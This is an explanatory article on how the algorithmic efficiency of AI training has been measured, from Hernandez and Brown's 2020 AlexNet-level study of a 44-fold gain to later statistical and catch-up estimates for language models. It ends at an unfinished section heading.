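# Measuring algorithmic efficiency as an indicator of AI progress: Hernandez and Brown (2020) and later estimates

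## How the 2020 study measured algorithmic efficiency

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. This computation, called training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. When a new method reaches the same result as an old one with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Researchers use the measure to tell how much of AI's progress comes from better methods and how much from more and faster chips.

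In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, published in May 2020, Hernandez and Brown of the AI company OpenAI measured how much compute it took to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. They found that it took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

### Holding the result fixed

AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms, but before 2020 only compute had a good measure. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had increased 300,000-fold since 2012. It left out data and algorithms as "difficult to track".

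The field recorded algorithmic progress as best scores on standard tests, but Hernandez and Brown give several reasons why these scores are hard to combine into an overall measure. Tests use different units, and equal steps within one unit can mean very different things. Going from 89 to 94 percent accuracy removes a bit under half of the errors, while going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent removes nearly all of them. A better score may come from a better method or from more compute, and most papers do not separate the two. Tests also become less useful as systems reach human performance, which took 15 years on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

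Computer scientists have long compared algorithms by counting the operations each one needs to produce the same output. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs on the order of n log n operations on average to sort n items, while many other methods need n². For a million items, that is roughly 20 million operations compared with a trillion. Nobody can do this analysis on paper for a neural network, because its answers are approximate and its task has no measure of difficulty as clear as the length of a list. But researchers can still pick a level of performance and compare how much training compute each generation of networks needs to reach it.

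Hernandez and Brown measured the computation used to train a network, not to run it, because they cared more about which systems people could build than about how efficiently those systems ran. They counted operations rather than memory or parameters because operations usually limited their own research.

Hernandez and Brown took their fixed level of performance from ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest built on this collection, which uses 1,000 categories of object. The organisers took photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowdworkers to label them. Entrants train their programs on the labelled photographs, then classify new ones whose labels the organisers withhold. Because a photograph can show several things but has only one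 official label, programs are usually scored by top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the official label is among the program's five best guesses.

AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the contest in 2012 and set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown trained their own copy, which reached 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, and made that the finishing line for every later network. (The original AlexNet paper reports 83.0 percent. Hernandez and Brown scored each photograph on a single central crop, which not all of the original papers did.)

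### Training sixteen networks

The comparison covers 16 architectures, or network designs, which specify how many layers a network has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Hernandez and Brown trained 15 of them on the same ImageNet photographs. They took most of the code from the example models of PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks, and the rest from other public implementations. For the newest network, EfficientNet-b0, they used figures its designers sent them.

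Each of the 15 networks trained for 90 passes through the dataset of 1.28 million images. Hernandez and Brown counted a network's compute only up to the first pass after which it did at least as well as AlexNet. For a network that finished far above AlexNet, the count therefore includes only the early part of training.

Hernandez and Brown did little tuning. They mostly kept PyTorch's suggested settings, and they found nothing better in a small search on one network, ResNet-18. Their main change was to the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the network makes after each batch of images. They kept AlexNet's original schedule, in which the rate drops tenfold every 30 passes, but for all the other networks they replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline. The results are quite sensitive to this choice.

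The cost of a network is then a product of three numbers:

training compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations per image and needed all 90 passes, while EfficientNet-b0 uses 0.39 billion and needed 4. Each pass has the same number of images for both models, so that number cancels, and the gain is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) = 69.3 / 1.56, or about 44.

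The totals in the paper's appendix don't match their stated unit. The appendix lists 266.1 for AlexNet and 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0 in a column headed "teraflop/s-days". One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 operations, and the formula above gives only about one teraflop/s-day for AlexNet's training. The printed numbers fit a unit of 10^15 operations and an extra factor of three, which give 0.77 × 1.28 × 90 × 3 = 266.1 for AlexNet and 0.39 × 1.28 × 4 × 3 = 6.0 for EfficientNet-b0. The formula leaves out this factor, which accounts for the full computation in training. A network first computes its output for an image, then works backwards through its layers to find how to adjust them, and the backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. OpenAI's 2018 analysis used the same factor.

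So the column heading is a misprint. *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* ("SOTA" stands for state of the art), the public record that OpenAI set up for later submissions, confirms this. It lists the two networks at 3.1 and 0.069 teraflop/s-days, the converted values of 266.1 and 6.0. The ratio of 44 is unaffected because the same factors multiply both networks' figures. The absolute numbers, however, depend on how operations are counted. The 2018 analysis put AlexNet at 470 × 10^15 operations, nearly twice the 2020 figure, because it counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while the 2020 table evidently counts them as one.

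### Sixteen months, and Moore's law

The 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over seven years amounts to 5.46 doublings, since 2 to the power 5.46 is about 44. Dividing 84 months by 5.46 gives a doubling time of 15.4 months. Fitting a straight line to all six record-setting networks on a logarithmic scale gives 15.8 months, which rounds to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report.

Hernandez and Brown compare this gain with Moore's law, originally an observation about how fast the number of transistors on a chip grows. In its summary of the study, OpenAI takes the law to mean that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 11 times as much computation after seven years (3.5 doublings). Better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an AlexNet-level classifier by a factor of 44 over the same period. Multiplied together, the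 two gains would cut the cost of training one nearly 500-fold.

The figure of 11 is a convention, not a measurement of how much chips improved in those years. OpenAI notes that the actual trend in operations per dollar had recently slowed. Hernandez and Brown also point out that Moore's law is a far more general trend than theirs, which concerns one level of accuracy on one dataset.

### Where the gain came from

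Six networks held the efficiency record at some point between 2012 and 2019. The last three columns give each network's gain over AlexNet and split it into fewer passes and less arithmetic per pass.

| Network | Published | Passes needed | Operations per image (billions) | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from cheaper passes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
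| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The networks improved on AlexNet's training efficiency in different ways. GoogLeNet does more than twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, and uses less training compute overall only because it needs far fewer passes through the training data. The ShuffleNets, small networks designed for mobile phones, need more passes than GoogLeNet but do very little arithmetic per image. EfficientNet-b0 needs the fewest passes and does half as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet.

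Many newer networks set no record, and two were less efficient than AlexNet by this measure. One was VGG-11, from the family of networks that *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced, and the other was a wide version of ResNet-50. To reach AlexNet's accuracy, VGG-11 needed 368 × 10^15 operations and the wide ResNet-50 needed 308 × 10^15, compared with 266 × 10^15 for AlexNet itself. VGG-11 reached a much higher final accuracy, 86.8 percent in Hernandez and Brown's training, but it took more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy level along the way. The 44-fold figure tracks the most efficient network available at each date, and a typical new network could be much less efficient.

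Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to five ideas, tentatively:

- Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections between a network's units, which saves arithmetic. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, and GoogLeNet alone brought a 4.3-fold gain.
- Batch normalization rescales the signals between layers during training so that they stay in a steady range. The 2015 paper that introduced it reported a 14-fold saving in reaching the accuracy of Inception, an earlier network. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without it and could not get the network to learn.
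- Residual connections are shortcuts that carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet have them.
- Appropriate scaling means giving the network the right size for the target. ResNet-50 is too big for AlexNet-level accuracy, and shrinking it made it 2.1 times more efficient at reaching that level.
- Architecture search hands part of the design work to a program that tries out many candidate networks. EfficientNet-b0 came out of such a search and was 1.8 times as efficient as the best ShuffleNet.

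Tan and Le (2019) combined the last two ideas in *EfficientNet*. They searched for a small network with high accuracy and a low operation count, then enlarged it by a fixed rule. For each doubling of the arithmetic, the network became 1.2 times deeper and 1.1 times wider, and the images became 1.15 times larger on each side. Hernandez and Brown applied this rule twice in reverse to shrink ResNet-50.

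How much each idea contributed to the 44-fold gain is mostly guesswork. Hernandez and Brown calculate that crediting sparsity with GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain leaves a factor of 5.8, out of ShuffleNet's 25, for batch normalization and residual connections. Measuring the contributions properly would require removing features from the successful networks one at a time, and they did only a little of that. Otherwise they relied on what the original designers credited, while noting that designers have a reason to overstate the importance of whatever is new in their work. Combining the ideas also doesn't necessarily multiply their gains.

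### Other tasks

One dataset and one accuracy level make a narrow base, so Hernandez and Brown collected what they could find elsewhere.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Gain | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet at ResNet-50's accuracy (92.9 percent) | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b1 | 10-fold | 4 years |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years |
| English–French translation, higher quality | GNMT | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year |
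| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year |
| Dota 2, a team video game | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5-fold | 2 months |

Hernandez and Brown mostly calculated these figures without running new experiments. For translation, they used an existing estimate that training Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation network, took 4.0 × 10^19 operations. The smaller version of the Transformer, the 2017 architecture that language models later adopted, took 3.3 × 10^18, and its designers told them that it matched Seq2Seq about 20 percent of the way through training. Dividing 4.0 × 10^19 by a fifth of 3.3 × 10^18 gives a 61-fold efficiency gain, or a doubling every six months. For Go, AlphaZero used an estimated 4.4 times less compute in total than its predecessor and matched it after 390,000 of 700,000 training steps, which gives a gain of about 8-fold (4.4 × 700/390).

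The games deserve the least weight. In each case a single research group improved its own system over a short time, and Hernandez and Brown distinguish those rates from the slower progress of a whole field. Some of the compute saved by retraining the Dota 2 system had originally gone into keeping up with rule changes, which the game's publisher made about every two weeks during the ten months of the original training. OpenAI's summary also gives the Dota 2 gap as three months, not two. The early gains still carry some weight, because after an 8-fold gain in one year, Go would need only another 3-fold gain over the next five years to beat the pace of image recognition.

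Hernandez and Brown give a doubling time of 17 months for ResNet-50-level performance, almost the same as the 16 months at AlexNet's level. However, the 10-fold gain in four years behind that figure works out to a doubling every 14 months. OpenAI's public record lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23. The 0.75 probably omits the factor of three for training. EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 passes through the training data at 0.70 billion operations per image, which comes to about 0.74 teraflop/s-days without the factor and 2.2 with it. Using 2.2 would make the gain roughly 8-fold. The rate is still similar to AlexNet's, but the underlying figures are too inconsistent to give much weight to the close match between 16 and 17 months.

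The computation needed to run a trained network also fell at a similar pace. Five years after AlexNet, ShuffleNet matched its accuracy at classifying images with 18 times fewer operations, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months.

### Earlier measurements in computer science

Hernandez and Brown report that most researchers who saw the 44-fold figure found it surprisingly high. Earlier work on other kinds of algorithm makes it less surprising. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) gathered evidence on logic-puzzle solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, mixed-integer programming and some machine learning. In many of these areas, gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. Chess programs, for instance, had gained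 about fifty Elo rating points a year over four decades, and hardware seemed to account for around half of that.

Grace advises readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, since people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast. She also found that progress in machine learning, measured in percentage accuracy, diminished steeply. But she warns against reading much into such slowdowns, because progress that slows by one measure can speed up by another. For example, accuracy gains in image classification had been shrinking, but the 2020 study found steady exponential improvement when it measured the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

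The cleanest precedent came from mixed-integer programming, which involves finding the best plan when some of the choices must be whole numbers, such as which coal mines to close or which ships to send. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports a test of twelve successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 1,892 real problems. He ran every version on identical machines and limited each problem to 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours). The software became about 29,000 times faster between the first version in 1991 and the last in 2007. A newer solver, Gurobi, started out about as fast as CPLEX and improved another 16.2-fold by 2012. The combined speedup is about 470,000-fold in 21 years, or a doubling every 13 months. Hernandez and Brown put the gain from Moore's law over the same period at about 1,500-fold.

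Hernandez and Brown caution that Bixby was chief executive of the company behind Gurobi and had an interest in showing large gains, but that the time limit understated the gains by cutting off old solvers that would have run for much longer. They also note that mixed-integer programming had the fastest measured progress of any related field they knew of. Progress was also less steady than an average suggests. One CPLEX release in 1998 brought a more than 10-fold speed-up by itself, when its developers built in some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had ignored.

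Later tests of solvers support the broad point better than the exact rate. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared modern logic solvers on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old solvers on modern computers, and found that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. For mixed-integer problems, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured a 50-fold gain from algorithms and a 20-fold gain from hardware. They consider the 50 a large underestimate, but taken at face value it implies a doubling every three to four years, far slower than Bixby's 13 months.

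## What the 44-fold figure can and cannot show

The 44-fold gain depends on where the comparison starts, how each network was trained, which tasks Hernandez and Brown chose and what they counted. They raise most of the doubts about this figure themselves, but still conclude that their method probably understates progress.

### The baseline and the tuning

AlexNet trained for 90 passes, but it had already reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62, only 0.3 points below its final score. Stopping there would have reduced the calculated gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown saw no simple way to correct for this, so they flagged it in a footnote. The trend changes less, since a 30-fold gain over seven years still means a doubling every 17 months, against 15 for a 44-fold gain. Rounding, by contrast, understates the gain, because EfficientNet-b0 exceeded AlexNet's accuracy during its fourth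 pass and the count includes all of that pass. Three passes would have made the gain 59-fold.

Training settings matter more. With the usual stepped learning-rate schedule, many newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly pass 31, just after the learning rate first dropped. Smoothing the schedule often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. GoogLeNet, for example, needed 8 passes with the smooth schedule. At 31 passes, its gain over AlexNet would have been 1.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold, and ShuffleNet v2's would have been 16-fold instead of 25-fold.

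The 44-fold endpoint does not depend on that change, because EfficientNet's designers supplied the figures for their own network. But they also shortened the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, from five passes to one. With the usual five, the network would still have been warming up at the end of the fourth pass.

Hernandez and Brown answer that only AlexNet's designers had optimised heavily for AlexNet-level accuracy. Designers of the later networks aimed for the best final score, so tuning those networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy sooner could only increase the measured gains. Their copy of AlexNet also probably started from better initial values than the original, which would make AlexNet look more efficient than it was.

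This answer is only partly convincing. AlexNet's designers also wanted a high final score rather than low training compute, and the 28 nearly useless passes at the end suggest that someone could have trained the network with less compute. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) warn against comparisons in which one method may be tuned for low training compute and the other not. They add that training time reflects the whole recipe, since different networks suit different settings. The 44-fold figure therefore compares a 2012 recipe with a 2019 recipe. That is reasonable for measuring overall algorithmic progress, but it gives little indication of how much the network designs themselves improved.

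### Which tasks, and how much effort

For their wider comparison, Hernandez and Brown looked for difficult tasks that had attracted interest for years and had enough public information to make an estimate. Every task they chose had received a lot of research time or compute, and researchers broadly agreed that progress on it had been large. We therefore can't learn much from this sample about tasks on which AI had made little progress. The Go and Dota 2 figures each come from a single group, so they add little breadth to the sample.

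Hernandez and Brown expect similar rates of efficiency gains on other well-funded tasks where AI has had visible success. They are less sure about other tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning. Most of the ideas they credit for the 44-fold gain, like residual connections and normalization, are not specific to images, but they accept that these ideas might bring only small gains elsewhere.

Private investment in AI startups also rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think this growth was probably important for keeping up the pace of progress. Because the 16-month doubling time comes from a period of rapidly growing resources, we can't infer from it how fast efficiency would improve with constant effort.

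### Operations, dollars and hours

Training a model takes time and money, and *DAWNBench*, a contest that the Stanford DAWN research group ran until March 2020, measured both. Entrants trained an ImageNet classifier to 93 percent top-5 accuracy, and the organisers ranked them by training time and by the cost of the cloud computers they used.

Hernandez and Brown report that the training cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. They date the cheaper run to September 2017, but the contest's results table, Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*, lists it under September 2018, eleven months after the organisers' starting entry. The number of operations needed to reach almost the same accuracy had fallen only about 10-fold in four years. The fall in cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

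The fall in cost also reflects a weak starting point. The organisers' entry used ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50 that needs about three times as many operations per image. In the same month they posted another ResNet-152 run, on different chips and software, that cost $1,113. The fall from that run is 88-fold. Counting operations avoids most of these complications, which is why Hernandez and Brown preferred it for isolating algorithmic progress.

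A network that needs fewer operations is not always faster. Chips also spend time moving data in and out of memory, and some operations have to wait for others to finish. Dehghani and colleagues compared published image classifiers and found that the EfficientNet family had some of the best accuracy for a given number of operations. But EfficientNets processed images more slowly than two rival families, RegNet and Swin Transformer, at similar operation counts. This is not surprising, since EfficientNet's designers had searched for networks with low operation counts.

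The difference shows up in training too. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), resized versions of the older ResNet design trained 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets under closely matched conditions, despite using more operations. This is because EfficientNet uses depthwise convolutions throughout. These sparse layers reduce arithmetic but need a lot of memory traffic for each operation, and according to *EfficientNetV2* (2021) they often can't make full use of modern chips. Sparsity is one of the five ideas behind the 44-fold gain, so the gain in hours on such chips was probably smaller than the gain in operations. None of these tests repeated the AlexNet comparison, so it is unclear how much smaller. The 2020 study also doesn't count other savings, including those from lower-precision arithmetic and software that keeps chips busier.

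The count also covers only the final training run, not failed runs or the search for a good design. Hernandez and Brown note that this omission can make the efficiency gain look smaller or larger than it was. Some new methods work under a wider range of settings and so reduce failed attempts, while architecture search uses a lot of compute before the final run begins. In an example from OpenAI's 2018 compute analysis, one early architecture search trained 12,800 small networks and used about 4,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet once. That search did not produce EfficientNet, and many users can benefit from a single search, but a measure based on final runs counts none of the compute used to find the design.

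### Progress before the first measurement

The method needs an existing system as its baseline, so it can't measure the progress that made that system possible. AlexNet was more accurate than any earlier program. Matching it with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but the 44-fold figure starts from the compute used to train AlexNet.

Hernandez and Brown consider this the main reason why 44 is probably too low. They imagine scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. They think this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. As a limiting case, they note that far enough back, the only available method for many problems was to try every possibility, and that modern methods are astronomically more efficient. From such examples they infer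 that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards, and that new capabilities might represent a further 100-fold gain or more.

Nobody ran the scaled-up DQN, and the 1,000 is a guess. Hernandez and Brown say that researchers generally can't observe gains of this kind directly, and suggest estimating them from scaling laws, which are curves fitted to how performance improves with training compute. Researchers could extend an old method's curve to a performance level the method never reached and read off the compute needed, though Hernandez and Brown concede that some of the resulting numbers would be too large to mean much.

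The argument is weaker for the AlexNet series because AlexNet's advantage over earlier methods already existed when the measurement began in 2012 and can't add to progress between 2012 and 2019. The argument applies better to capabilities that first appeared during those years, such as Seq2Seq's translations in 2014 or AlphaGo's play in 2016. It gives good reason to think that a single fixed target misses part of the field's progress, but it does not establish how much.

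### Effective compute

Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs used more compute, and each operation also achieved more. Hernandez and Brown combine the two trends as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If methods have become 25 times more efficient since 2012, a run today can achieve as much as a run 25 times as large with 2012 methods.

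Hernandez and Brown took their figure for the growth in training compute, a 300,000-fold increase, from OpenAI's 2018 analysis. That analysis covered well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail. Where possible, the analysts counted operations from the network's design. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of full capacity. The two methods agreed closely for AlexNet, and the analysts generally aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Compute in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years before 2012. Most of the increase came from using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Moore's law would account for only an 8-fold increase over six years.

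The estimate for 2012 to 2018 is then:

growth in effective compute = 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

The second factor is 25, not 44, because ShuffleNet v2 still held the efficiency record when the period ended in 2018.

Multiplying the factors makes sense only under strong assumptions, including that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* describes a simple picture in which a better method shifts the whole curve of capability against compute by a constant factor. But the 25-fold gain comes from networks trained to AlexNet's accuracy, and the estimate applies it to training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. In later experiments, some methods brought larger gains at larger scales.

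The efficiency gain also has to carry over between tasks. The 300,000-fold increase in compute runs from an image classifier to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, while the 25-fold efficiency gain was measured only on image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown limit the claim to the kinds of systems that used close to the most compute in 2018. They argue that 25-fold is probably an underestimate for these systems, since translation had seen a 61-fold gain in three years.

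Finally, the old methods would have to be able to reach 2018 performance. Hernandez and Brown imagine giving a 2012 model more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. That may not always be enough, because, as Dehghani and colleagues point out, a method can reach one level of accuracy quickly and never reach a slightly higher one. If an old method levels off in this way, no amount of extra compute will make it match the new method.

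Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. Even if every assumption holds, a threefold error in the compute trend alone would put the product between 2.5 million and 22 million. The estimate is best read as a rough illustration of how the two trends compound.

### Retraining GPT-2

Later retraining exercises allow a similar comparison for language models. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, retrained a model to the level of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), he puts the original training cost at about $43,000, for running 32 Google TPU v3 chips for a week. His own model slightly beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73. He attributes the roughly 600-fold fall in cost to better hardware, software, algorithms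 and data together.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach tried to separate these causes for an earlier run, Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 for $672. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a factor of 10, and fewer operations for about a factor of 3. From a starting cost of $50,000, this leaves a factor of about 2.5 (Gundlach gives 2.25) for software and fuller use of the chips. The inputs are uncertain enough that this last factor could be negligible or fairly large.

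Dividing the 2026 result by the same factor of 10 for hardware leaves a gain of about 60-fold from everything else. That is close to the 44-fold gain in image classification, also over seven years, although the 60-fold figure includes savings from software and chip use that an operation count would miss. The baseline problem also applies here. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, whereas later reproductions generally go through a larger collection once. Gundlach suspects that OpenAI could have trained the model much more efficiently in 2019 just by using more text and repeating less of it.

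In a related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a small GPT-2-style model to a set pretraining loss. They all use eight H100 chips, so differences in hardware don't affect the comparison. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations.

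That is far faster than the 2020 trend, but much of the speedup came from catching up with existing research. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques taken directly from existing papers and software libraries, another 3-fold to adaptations of earlier work, and only 1.6-fold to ideas invented for the contest. The official record also leaves out failed attempts. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, far more than the cost of the few minutes of computing in a record run.

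## Estimates from published models and controlled experiments

Hernandez and Brown had to train fifteen networks to measure progress at one level of accuracy on one task. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, instead fit a statistical model to others' published results. In this model, a system's performance depends on its training compute, training data and publication date. The date stands in for the quality of the methods available at the time. If systems from 2020 do better than systems from 2016 that used as much compute and data, the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

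Leaving out data, a simple version is:

performance = k × ln(training compute) + g × years + constant

Here k is the effect of compute on performance, and g is the performance gained each year at fixed compute. Cutting compute by a factor of M lowers performance by k × ln(M), so after a year of progress a developer can match last year's performance with e^(g/k) times less compute. If k is 1 and g is 0.69, for example, the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year. This saving depends heavily on k, which is hard to estimate precisely.

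### The first estimates for images and text

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this approach to published ImageNet results. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 percent interval of 0.244 to 0.775. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the required compute halves every nine months, with an interval of about 5 to 15 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls just outside that interval. The two studies measure slightly different things, since Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model covers many levels of accuracy, including some far above AlexNet's.

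Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did the same for text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 published evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, and "threefold a year" became the usual figure for algorithmic progress. That figure covers pretraining up to 2023, so it excludes later gains from training models to reason at length before answering.

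### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale to track progress for longer than any single benchmark stays useful. It gives each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, which Epoch AI compares to rating both players and puzzles in chess. A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models, the scale puts the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

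To estimate k, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then subtracted the part of each model's capability that its compute explained. Among the most capable models, the remainder rose by 0.297 units a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so each year developers needed about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

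The range around this estimate runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. Llama 2 alone implies a 4-fold yearly gain, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Ho and colleagues also tried a direct check that doesn't need k. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability, found the first model to reach each band, and tracked later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. Across the ten bands, gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They trust this method less because each band contains few models, and a short gap between two of them can produce an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold reduction over a year would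 give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

Their appendix has two more estimates from largely the same data:

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the three Llama families (main estimate) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Direct comparison of models in the same capability band | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |
| k from all models with a compute estimate | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |

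Compute grew and methods improved together over these years, so a regression has little information with which to separate their effects, as the last two rows illustrate. Estimating k from all models attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, which makes k too large and the efficiency gain too small.

Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* that a similar bias can arise among models from the same year. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit overstates the effect of compute and understates algorithmic progress. If developers with little compute have the better methods, the fit overstates algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite this as a reason why the 2024 estimate for language models might be about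 ten times too high in total. But it is not obvious whether developers with more compute have better or worse methods, since rich laboratories can hire the best researchers, while poorer ones have more reason to economise.

Epoch AI likewise warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also says in its commentary that most of the measured gain may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a somewhat misleading name.

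### Catching up with an existing model

A much higher estimate appeared in December 2025 on the online forum LessWrong. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, also posted on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how quickly later developers can match an existing capability. It follows essentially the same procedure as the direct check by Ho and colleagues, but uses capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, the author fitted a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier one.

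The weighted average of the slopes is a 57-fold gain a year, and the median is 16-fold. Slopes for individual levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author thinks the gain is about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the claim. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A 60-fold yearly rate would predict a saving of roughly tenfold over that period, and the tenfold figure doesn't count the improvement in score.

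Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result came largely from two large, inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which made later models look efficient by comparison. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold, with the median unchanged at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method overstates progress. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, so they save training compute partly by using more compute each time they run.

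Shah and the author ended up with fairly similar views, and both thought threefold a year was too low for catch-up. They also forecast how far the minimum compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would fall in one year. The author predicted a 20-fold reduction and Shah about 13-fold.

Catch-up is probably easier than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, and can train a small model on a large model's outputs without counting the compute used to train the large one. A 20-fold catch-up rate is therefore compatible with much slower improvement in what leading developers can do with a given amount of compute.

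### Removing innovations one at a time

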